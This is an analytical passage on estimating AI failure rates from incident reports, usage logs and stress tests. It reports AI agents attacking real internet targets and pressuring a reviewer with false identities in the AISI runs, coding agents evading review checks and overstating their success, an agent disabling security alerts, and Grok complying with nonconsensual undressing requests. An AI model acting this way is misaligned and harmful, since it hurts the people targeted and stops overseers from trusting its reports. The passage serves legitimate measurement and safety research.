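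To get that kind of evidence, an analyst could sample each model's known failures, perhaps from complaints to the companies, and check how many also appear in the incident database. The sample would have to be large. If one failure in 1,000 reaches the database, even 5,000 known failures would yield only about five matches.

If usage were known, dividing each model's failures by its number of conversations would shift the bounds, but the upper bound would still be 100 times the lower.

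### What an E-value measures

The *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, shows how strong a hidden difference between two groups would have to be to explain an observed result. It starts from a *risk ratio*, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If users of one chatbot are three times as likely to experience a failure as users of another, the E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. If the chatbots are equally safe, an unrecorded user trait, such as hostility, could explain the whole difference only if it were at least 5.4 times as common among the first chatbot's users and made a failure at least 5.4 times as likely. Either figure can be lower if the other is higher. For example, a trait only 3.5 times as common would have to make failures at least 15 times as likely.

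These thresholds are minimums, and a trait that meets them may still explain very little. If 10% of the first chatbot's users had a trait that just met both 5.4 thresholds, it would produce a risk ratio of only about 1.3. The trait would produce the full ratio of 3 only if everyone who used the first chatbot had it.

But a high E-value is less reassuring for AI than it might be for a medicine, because users can differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Models A and B were equally safe in every context, but B's crude failure rate was 5.5 times A's, which gives a high E-value of about 10.5. Hostile conversations were ten times as common for B and a thousand times as likely as other conversations to end in failure, which was enough to explain the whole gap.

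The E-value also covers only *confounding*, in which something about the users affects both which model they choose and how often they experience failures. It doesn't cover selective reporting of this kind. If journalists notice the first chatbot's failures three times as often, a ratio of 3 will appear even if the users are identical, so a bias of 3 is enough to produce the result, rather than the E-value of 5.4. An analyst who cites the E-value as protection against selective reporting will therefore overstate how secure the result is.

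### When reporting changes midway

Trends survive biased reporting only while the bias stays the same, and scandals and new rules can change it abruptly.

OpenAI's new framework changes when the company reports incidents. It used to wait until it could combine several instances in one report or put them in the documentation for a new model. It called its past disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*. Now any employee can flag a case for investigation, and the company aims to publish sooner, even before it has explained or fixed the behaviour. The number of published cases should therefore rise after September 2026 even if the models behave as before. A plot of these cases over time should show the periods before and after the change as separate series.

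New rules can also make disclosures a poorer guide to actual risk. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found US companies' warnings about cyberattacks were associated with later breaches. After the financial regulator issued guidance in 2011, companies began to give such warnings regardless of how exposed they were, and the association weakened.

Publicity can have a much larger effect. In 2007 the maker of a common thyroid medicine in New Zealand changed the tablets' appearance and inactive ingredients but not the active ingredient. Health authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in about 30 years, then received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change, amid heavy media coverage (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, *BMJ*, 2009). The reporting rate rose roughly 2,000-fold. Some patients may have reacted to the new ingredients, but that can't plausibly explain an increase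 of this size.

Some of the same researchers later found that reports of particular symptoms increased after television coverage mentioned them. This is a problem for disproportionality analysis as well as for trends, because the coverage changed the mix of complaints about a single product.

Few AI stories are likely to have such an extreme effect, but much smaller changes in reporting would be enough to create the trends that analysts are trying to explain. For example, self-harm entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold from 2024 to 2025, while relevant conversations rose an estimated threefold. If each incident also became twice as likely to be reported, that would account for the rest of the rise. The Raine family's lawsuit, filed in August 2025, could easily have increased reporting that much.

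Trends are more trustworthy over short periods when the source, its rules and the level of publicity stay much the same. It may also help to count only the most serious harms, which are harder to overlook. This works fairly well for fatal car crashes, because the police investigate them whether or not the car was in the news. It works less well for suicides that may have involved a chatbot, because somebody has to find the person's conversations, and relatives are more likely to look for them after reading about another family's case.

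## How much hostile users explain

Even with complete reporting, a company could argue that most of its model's failures came from people trying to cause them. Elon Musk argued this in January 2026, when users of the social network X were getting his company's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. TechRadar's *It will refuse to produce anything illegal* quotes him as saying that Grok makes images "only according to user requests" and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts may sometimes produce something unexpected.

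Incident data mix two propensities that should be considered separately. *Compliance* is the probability that a model carries out a harmful request. *Unprompted harm* is harm that nobody asked for, such as an agent deleting the wrong files while tidying a folder. Musk was right that users asked for Grok's images. But compliance is also a property of the model, because models differ in whether they carry out the same harmful request.

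Whether harm counts as unprompted depends on whose requests the analyst considers. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in an email, the attacker asked for the harm but the user did not. For each incident in their study, Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore identify whether the agent broke a rule set by the user, the developer or a third party whose systems it touched.

The two propensities also need different remedies. Training a model to refuse more requests lowers compliance, but it doesn't make an agent less likely to delete someone's files by mistake.

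### The share of failures from hostile use

Two numbers determine what share of a model's failures comes from hostile use. One is the misuse base rate, h. The other is r, the number of times more likely the model is to fail in a hostile conversation than in an ordinary one:

Share of failures from hostile use = hr / (hr + 1 − h)

The invented models A and B both fail a thousand times as often in hostile conversations, so r is 1,000 for each. A's misuse base rate is 0.1%, so hostile users account for 1/(1 + 0.999), or about 50%, of its failures. B's rate is 1%, so they account for 10/(10 + 0.99), or about 91%. B's maker could truthfully blame hostile users for a much larger share of failures than A's maker could, although the models are identical.

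Other plausible values give almost any answer:

| Misuse base rate | r = 100 | r = 1,000 | r = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

A high hostile share can be a sign of a good model. If B's maker halved the failures in ordinary conversations, the hostile share would rise from 91% to 95%, and halving B's compliance with hostile users instead would lower it to about 83%.

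If B refused every hostile request, it would have 10 fewer failures per million conversations, the same reduction as if its hostile users had left. So the 91% does not mean that a better model could achieve only a little.

### Why intent is hard to label

To use the formula, an analyst has to know which users are hostile. Companies can't find this out by asking users, so they rely on classifiers, which are models that flag suspicious conversations. When hostile users are rare, even a good classifier mostly flags innocent people.

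Suppose that 100 of 100,000 users are hostile. A classifier with 95% sensitivity catches 95 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 99,900, that adds 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged users, or 9%, are then hostile. An analyst who counted every flagged user as hostile would estimate that 1.1% of users are hostile, 11 times the true figure.

Such a classifier also understates differences between models in the share of users who are hostile. If 1% of a second model's users were hostile, the classifier would flag 1.9% of that model's users. That is only 1.8 times the share flagged for the first model, although the second has ten times the share of hostile users.

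An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the flagged share by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing the result by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. In the first example this gives (1.094 − 1)/(95 − 1), or 0.1%, which is the true share. But a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the estimate greatly. If the true false-positive rate were 1.1% and the analyst assumed 1%, the estimate would double to 0.2%. If it were 0.9%, the estimate would fall slightly below zero.

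Measuring a false-positive rate that precisely requires people to check a lot of conversations, and they may not be able to tell which users are hostile either. A romance scammer's messages can look like anyone else's flirting. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. Much of the text such a network needs, like a friendly reply to a stranger, would be harmless in another account.

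The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's recent search for misuse after it found that contractors had been using its models without the usual filters against biological weapons. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, fewer than one for every 100,000 chats. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

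About 95% of the flagged transcripts had an explanation that depended on who was typing. A red-teamer and a terrorist might send the same words. Being employed as a red-teamer doesn't rule out malice either, because Anthropic admits that before April 2026 a malicious actor could probably have got that job at one of its vendors. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-team transcripts, chosen at random. If 12 of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them more than a third of the time.

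The review is still better than most evidence about the base rate of misuse, because it covered everyone in a known population. But those people were paid contractors, who probably have less interest in misuse than the public does and far more reason to imitate misuse.

### What developers' misuse reports count

Developers' regular threat reports are less useful for this purpose because they mainly count what the companies caught, rather than giving it as a share of users. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025). Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

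Counts of misuse networks could be far below the true number of hostile users. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, so if only 0.1% of them were hostile, there would be 850,000 hostile users. One network may contain many accounts, but 40 networks could still be a tiny fraction of all misuse, or they could be most of the organised misuse.

Companies also choose which cases they describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. In a statement carried by the radio station WDBO, Anthropic said the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. An analyst who used them to estimate the mix of misuse would greatly overestimate the share of spying and greatly underestimate the share of petty fraud.

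Some of the cases record a user's failed plan rather than a model failure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations, and OpenAI later found online activity that matched some of the tactics in them. A tally of misuse attempts would include this user whether or not ChatGPT had complied, so it measures users' hostility more than the model's compliance.

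### Why hostile users choose permissive models

A model's compliance partly determines how many hostile users it has, because people who want harmful output have a reason to go where they can get it. A company therefore can't attribute its misuse base rate entirely to bad luck with its customers.

Suppose that 1,000 hostile users each try once a week to get harmful output from one of two models. One model complies half the time and the other 5% of the time. Users stay with a model that complies and switch after a refusal. The numbers settle when as many users leave each model as join it, with about 655 on the permissive model and 345 on the strict one. The permissive model then produces about 328 harmful outputs a week and the strict one 17, a ratio of 19, although the permissive model is only ten times as likely to comply.

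For an analyst comparing how the models respond to the same request, the answer is a factor of 10, and the extra factor of 1.9 is a distortion. But a regulator who wants to know what difference the permissive model makes also needs to count the movement of users between them. If the permissive model became as strict as its rival, and the users had nowhere else to go, total harmful output would fall from about 345 a week to 50. The misuse base rate depends partly on the model, so removing it from the comparison would hide some of this effect.

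Real users have other reasons for choosing a model, including price, privacy and habit, so a high misuse base rate is only weak evidence that a model is permissive. They may also use several models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that this is increasingly common among the threat actors the company caught. It describes an operation, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. OpenAI's records would show a request for text, and any harmful video would be counted against another company's model.

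### The Grok images

Grok had a reputation for permissiveness before the scandal. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk had pitched it as an edgier alternative to rivals with more safeguards, and that its image generator had a "spicy mode" for adult content. In late December 2025, it apparently began granting large numbers of requests to alter photos that other people had posted on X.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's X account in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on it, a 14-fold increase. They also describe a separate estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for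 the research group AI Forensics, provides an earlier sample.

| Source | Images examined | Dates | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% | People in minimal clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% | Sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 | From 29 December, for 11 days | 65% | Sexualised images of men, women or children |

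All three used AI models to sort the images, and people checked some of the results. Sampling error explains little of the difference between their figures. With a random sample of 20,000, the margin of error on CCDH's 65% is less than one percentage point. The definitions matter much more, since CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, while Conger and colleagues counted only women.

CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling this up to the 4.6 million images Grok made gives about 3 million. The estimate for children, about 23,000, is less precise because it comes from only 101 images in the sample. Its 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from chance alone. Vergnolle (2026) gives the figure as "at least 23,000" in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital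 Services Act*, but the true number could just as easily be lower.

These shares don't measure how often Grok complied with requests, because the samples contain only images it produced. If users had requested 650 sexualised images and 350 other images, and Grok had produced them all, 65% of its images would be sexualised. The share would be the same if users had requested 6,500 sexualised images instead of 650 and Grok had refused nine in ten of those requests.

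The shares aren't base rates of misuse either. CCDH did not analyse the prompts or original photos, or establish whether anyone had consented, as Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Some people may have asked for pictures of themselves. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that at least a quarter asked for an image. If each request had produced one image, and 53% of those images showed people in minimal clothing, they would account for about 13% of mentions, so the same behaviour would look four times as common per image as per mention.

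A sample of requests is closer to what an analyst needs. The Guardian reports that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts prompting Grok and found that nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. In some posts, users coached one another on what to write.

Intent is much easier to label when so many requests are hostile. The hypothetical classifier that was correct for about 9% of the users it flagged would be correct more than 99% of the time if three-quarters of requests were hostile. Yet Grok was instructed to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women, although its instructions also prohibited sexual material involving children, according to Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*. That assumption is reasonable for chatbot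 users in general, nearly all of whom probably have good intent, but it is a poor rule for people who ask a chatbot to undress a stranger.

The best evidence about compliance comes from a test by nine Reuters reporters. In mid-January, they sent Grok photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%), including 31 in which the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all of the identical or nearly identical requests the reporters sent them.

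Since the requests were the same, hostile users can't explain this difference. The reporters weren't hostile in the usual sense, as everyone in the photos knew about the test. Musk's reference to adversarial hacking doesn't fit either, because the reporters made their requests in plain English. However, the 82% applies only to requests they chose. In a second batch two weeks later, Grok complied with 29 of 43 (67%), and chance alone could account for the drop. The failed requests are also hard to interpret, because Grok described only seven of the 24 across both batches as inappropriate, and some of the others ended in a generic error message.

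X's restrictions give some further evidence. On 8 January X limited image generation on its platform to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. This changed who could use the feature but not how Grok responded to them. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing. DW reports that these applied to paying users too. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis, though Conger and colleagues found that it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users' wishes probably didn't change much that week. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app was still undressing people.

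The 14-fold surge is harder to attribute. Grok had apparently become more likely to edit strangers' photos, Musk's posts had advertised the feature, and the results appeared in public, where others could copy the idea. Any of these would attract hostile users, and all three happened within a couple of weeks. The episode is strong evidence that Grok complied with requests that its rivals refused. It is also consistent with hostile users moving to a permissive model, but nobody has shown how many came from elsewhere.

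Hostile users' share of incidents may be far smaller than their share of the harm, because a single incident can include a large amount of harm. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) records about 3 million images as one incident.

### Harm from harmless instructions

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that occurred without hostile users in computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They excluded harmful requests, hidden instructions from attackers, and simple slips such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". They kept cases in which the agent worked towards a harmful result that the user had not intended.

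In one example, the user wanted an account with limited access to a computer. The agent set it up but also switched on password logins for the whole machine, which made every account easier to attack.

The researchers began with everyday tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of computer-use agents. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible harm and reworded the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. Other models checked that the new wording was realistic and did not ask for the harm. This produced 361 reworded instructions based on 66 tasks. An agent then carried out each instruction. If the agent did no harm, a model reviewed the attempt and changed the wording again, for up to ten rounds.

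| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks using several programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

These are the shares of starting instructions that led to harm in at least one round when GPT-5 reworded them. For Haiku, about one in ten led to harm that the automated grader rated high or critical.

This is convincing evidence that agents can do serious damage without a hostile user. The percentages are far higher than anyone should expect in ordinary use, because a model was searching for wording that would lead to harm. Depending on the version of the experiment, 69% to 86% of the successes came only after the model reworded the starting instruction. Even without a search, an agent with a 12% chance of causing harm on each attempt would have about a 72% chance of causing harm at least once in ten attempts.

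Jones and colleagues tried to confirm that the new wording caused the harm. They ran the original tasks five times with Haiku and with Operator, and kept only tasks in which the agent never did anything harmful. Five runs are too few to establish this. A task that goes wrong one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing that check, and then a 65% chance of going wrong at least once in the next ten attempts, even if the wording stays the same. Some of the harm may therefore come from repetition. That harm would still be unprompted, but it would be weaker evidence of the effect of vague instructions. The Opus results cover a smaller sample without this check, so they don't show that Opus is more dangerous than Haiku.

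The grader also made mistakes. Three researchers reviewed a sample of the cases it had labelled harmful and agreed with 79.5% of the labels. If that rate held for all of Haiku's operating-system results, the 72.5% would fall to about 58%.

A follow-up experiment is more useful for comparing models. The researchers took 117 instructions that people had confirmed as harmless in wording but harmful in effect, and gave each one to seven other agents three times. The share that led to harm at least once ranged from 35% for EvoCUA-32B to 54% for OpenCUA-72B, both open-source agents. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. This is a kind of standardised comparison, but it covers only tasks that people selected because they had already led Haiku or Opus to cause harm.

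Many of these failures began with a vague request from the user, such as one to clean up some files, which the agent interpreted too broadly. A more careful user might have avoided the problem, but the agent still failed, because vague requests are normal and users reasonably expect an agent to handle them without deleting too much.

### The 10 runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had seven models try to break into two simulated computer networks so that it could compare the networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took unprompted action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who reviewed it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence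 of real-world harm.

Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI called the attacks "unprompted". The word is accurate in that nobody asked the agents to target real people. But AISI had given them a hacking task, so they only had to pick the wrong target, whereas an assistant asked to tidy a folder would also have had to start hacking unasked.

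Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. That formula assumes the runs were independent, which they weren't. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. One unusual run may have raised the rate in several others, and the real uncertainty is wider than that interval.

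The same problem affects the comparison between Claude Mythos 5, with nine of the ten runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with one. Mythos 5 may partly have been following traces it had left earlier.

AISI ran the agents with open internet access and with cyber filters disabled, a combination the public can't get. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The misconfigured prompts led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within the rules, but this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also attacked real targets in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

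The 8% therefore can't be used as a failure rate for ordinary use, where most people aren't asking for an attack and the filters are on. It also doesn't measure how often the models would disobey a clear rule, because AISI had not told them to leave real people alone. Such a rule might have helped, as an explicit ban did in Anthropic's reruns of Claude Opus 4.7.

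## What developers' usage logs can establish

AISI's 8% came from an unusual test, but AI companies also keep logs of ordinary use. A company can measure exposure from these logs by counting its conversations exactly. Failures are harder to count because the logs don't mark them. With billions of messages, the company has to have a model read a sample to find them. The resulting failure rate depends on which conversations the company samples and how often the model misjudges them.

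### What companies measure

Some systems summarise conversations so that staff don't have to read them. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a model to write a short summary of each conversation that omits identifying details, then groups similar summaries and hides any group that is too small. The groups show analysts what people do with a model, which helps them estimate the mix of contexts it is used in. Clio is less useful for rare failures, because a failure that happened twice would not form a large enough group to appear.

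OpenAI's AI judges, which examine conversations where the user's mood gets worse, can find failures that nobody had listed in advance. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) explains that the judges score each problem from 0 to 7, and other models then group similar problems. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the macro deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user complained. Because the search starts with unhappy users, it can't show how common such failures are. It would also tend to miss failures that people enjoy, such as flattery.

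To measure frequency, OpenAI grades a random sample. Williams and colleagues did this for about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March 2026, as the final check on their forecasts from deployment simulation. These are some of the rates they had not singled out as forecasting successes or failures:

| Behaviour | Flags per 100,000 replies | Approximate number of flags |
|---|---|---|
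| Claiming to have finished work that it hadn't done | 259 | 1,800 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 247 | 1,700 |
| Harassment | 63 | 440 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 32 | 220 |
| Reinforcing delusional or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | 36 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 26 |

These are crude rates, so they depend on what users ask. The self-harm rate is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with self-harm. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, or 50 in every 100,000. If all 3.7 failures came in response to those 50 messages, the model would fail on about 7% of them. The failure rate and the 0.05% estimate come from different months and groups of users, so the 7% is only a rough illustration.

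Chance also matters for the rarest behaviours. The data can't show whether GPT-5.2, with a self-harm rate of 5.0 per 100,000, was less safe than GPT-5.4, with a rate of 3.7. GPT-5.2's sample was only about 200,000 conversations, so its rate is based on about 10 flags and has a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 9.2.

### Coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. Its *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that took an instruction not to send Slack messages as a reason to disable security alerts. Staff use reflects researchers' habits and may not represent other settings, according to the same page. Safeguards that block an action also hide what the agent would have done next.

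OpenAI replayed staff coding tasks with Sol and Astra, and the grader flagged severe misbehaviour in about 0.1% of runs. The replay may be a fair guide to live use, because when Williams and colleagues replayed staff tasks with GPT-5.4, the model that had originally done them, they found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real records.

Transluce, an outside group, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public dataset and from its own work in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. It found severe cases of agents evading checks on their work in 1.9% of sessions and of agents overstating their success in 1.8%. These rates are far higher than OpenAI's, but the definitions differ. For example, Transluce counted an agent that merged code without the required review, while OpenAI's severe category covers actions such as deleting stored data without permission.

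Transluce also reports rates for individual models but warns against comparing them, because people used the models for different tasks. A model can't evade review rules in a session that has none, so a model used mostly for informal projects would look well behaved. Transluce says a fair comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each model.

### Whose conversations are missing

The ChatGPT rates exclude everything that deployment simulation excludes, such as business accounts and people who don't let OpenAI use their data. Williams and colleagues also left out OpenAI employees, the coding agent Codex and Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history.

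Some of these gaps could matter a lot. People may well prefer a Temporary Chat for embarrassing, distressing or illegal requests. If the missing conversations made up half of all use and went wrong five times as often as the rest, the overall failure rate would be three times the published rate.

A comparison between two of OpenAI's models is more reliable because the same exclusions apply to both. It would still be inaccurate if one model's problems were concentrated in the excluded traffic.

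Usage logs have a larger gap for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so the developer has no log of much of their use. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that such models make it hard for their developers to observe incidents.

### When most flags are false

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity flags 0.5% of chats. Its specificity is 99.6%, which means that it wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless chats. The same correction as for hostile users gives a true rate of (0.005 − 0.004)/(0.9 − 0.004), or about 0.11%. Roughly four in five flags are false alarms. The answer changes dramatically with tiny changes in specificity:

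| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.44% |
| 99.7% | 0.22% |
| 99.6% | 0.11% |
| 99.5% | 0 |

If specificity were 99.5%, false alarms alone would explain every flag. People would have to check about 15,000 harmless chats to measure the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points. Even then, the true rate of the flagged behaviour could be anywhere from zero to 0.22%.

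Having people check the flagged chats is more efficient. In a sample of 100,000, the grader would flag 500, and reviewers could discard the 400 or so that were harmless. The missed failures are harder to find because the 99,500 unflagged chats would contain only about 11 of them. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those chats would probably find none.

Transluce used a version of this approach with a second model. Claude Opus 5 judged each session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe flag before deciding whether to keep it. This should remove many false alarms, but it can't recover cases that the first judge missed. Transluce found that agents that misled users by omission were especially hard to catch. It also instructed the judge, in its rubric, not to call a case severe if the consequences were unknown. The true share of severe cases may therefore be higher than 2%.

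OpenAI's rates for ChatGPT are the graders' raw results, uncorrected for errors. For the rarest behaviours, false alarms must be very uncommon. A grader that flags 3.7 replies in 100,000 can wrongly flag about 3.7 at most, so its specificity is about 99.996% or better. But all of those flags could be false alarms, and the grader could also be missing most failures.

Results from a test set don't resolve this either. OpenAI tested the AI judges that Sheahan describes on a set with a larger share of bad conversations than real traffic has. This makes sensitivity practical to measure, but a smaller share of flags will be correct in real traffic, where failures are rarer.

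A grader's accuracy may also change from one model to the next, as it may have done between Sol and Astra.

### Failures too rare to appear

A failure can still be possible even if it never appears in a sample of n chats. If each chat independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

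To show that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million chats, a company would therefore need 30 million chats without one. If the grader caught only half of all failures, the company would need 60 million. A grader with 99.6% specificity would also raise about 120,000 false alarms in 30 million chats, and somebody would have to rule out each one. Even a rate of one in 10 million would mean 100 failures a day for a product with a billion chats a day.

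Comparing two models takes even more data. If the safer model fails once in 10 million chats and the other fails twice as often, detecting the difference would take about 250 million chats with each, enough to expect 25 failures from the safer model and 50 from the other.

The rule of three also assumes that the company knows what it is looking for. Williams and colleagues wanted to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour, and they assumed that their automated audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could use 700,000 conversations to rule out only those with a rate above about one in 35,000. For a known failure and a perfect grader, finding no cases in that many conversations would have ruled out rates above one in 233,000. There is little evidence that the audit is as sensitive as they assumed, because calculator hacking, the one new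 behaviour it is known to catch, was fairly common.

### Sampling where failures are likely

*Stratified sampling* makes better use of a limited budget. The company uses a classifier that needs little compute to divide chats into risky and ordinary ones. It then grades a larger share of the risky chats and weights the results to match real traffic.

Suppose the classifier marks 1% of chats as risky. The company grades 100,000 risky chats and finds 200 failures, a rate of 0.2%. Since risky chats are 1% of the total, they contribute 20 failures per million chats. A random sample of 200,000 chats would have contained only about four of these failures, too few for a precise estimate.

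The company also grades 100,000 ordinary chats and finds no failures. By the rule of three, their failure rate could still be as high as 30 per million. The total could therefore be roughly 20 to 50 per million, and most of the uncertainty comes from the chats that looked safe. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a future improvement to their method, but it works well only if the classifier finds nearly all the dangerous chats.

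Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same idea to the different replies a model might give to one request. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample replies from the altered version, and weight each one. If the altered version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate the probability of a harmful reply when it was about one in 10,000.

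Usage logs usually contain one reply to each request, so they can't directly reveal the risk that a model will give a harmful answer when the same request is repeated many times. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They first took one reply to each, using a setting that always picks the most likely next word, and the model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 replies to each.

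Grader error could easily inflate a figure like 74%. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. False alarms probably explain only a little of the 74%, because the same judge found harmful answers to 17.9% of requests when grading another model, Olmo-3-7B. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can use it only on open models.

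### Forecasting from near misses

Another approach is to measure how close a model comes to failing and extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability p that each test prompt will produce a harmful reply. It converts p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should rise by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The paper fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

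For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 prompts produces harm 1.1% of the time, which is a score of −1.5. If the line rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should have a score of −0.5, or a 19% chance of harm, although nobody has seen that prompt.

The team first tested Claude models on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. Only 34% of forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

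Later tests of the method gave mixed results. Angell and colleagues combined it with their own estimates and found that it accurately predicted both average and worst-case harm on new requests. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on prompts labelled toxic in WildChat. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

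Differences in the prompts probably explain much of this disagreement. Jones, Tong and colleagues had a model generate all the prompts for a given substance from the same instructions, so a small sample resembled a large one. Real users' prompts are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast will be too low if real use includes a rare, dangerous kind of request that is missing from the test sample. No method of extrapolation can fix this if the common requests carry little information about the rare one.

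Their solution is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In the example with the large error, this brought the forecast to within a factor of two. But a company would have to make this change before release, so it doesn't help with analysing the logs of existing models.

### One failure or 700

The rule of three also fails when chats are not independent. If each user contributes m chats, and ρ is the correlation between failures in chats from the same user, n chats are equivalent to only about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 30 chats per user and a correlation of 0.1, 30 million chats would be equivalent to about 7.7 million independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 2.6 million instead of one in 10 million.

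One user can strongly affect the results. A single user accounted for almost half of Transluce's severe cases of agents evading checks, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules that agents could break. If that user contributed only a small share of all sessions, the rate for everyone else would be about 1%, compared with 1.9% for all users.

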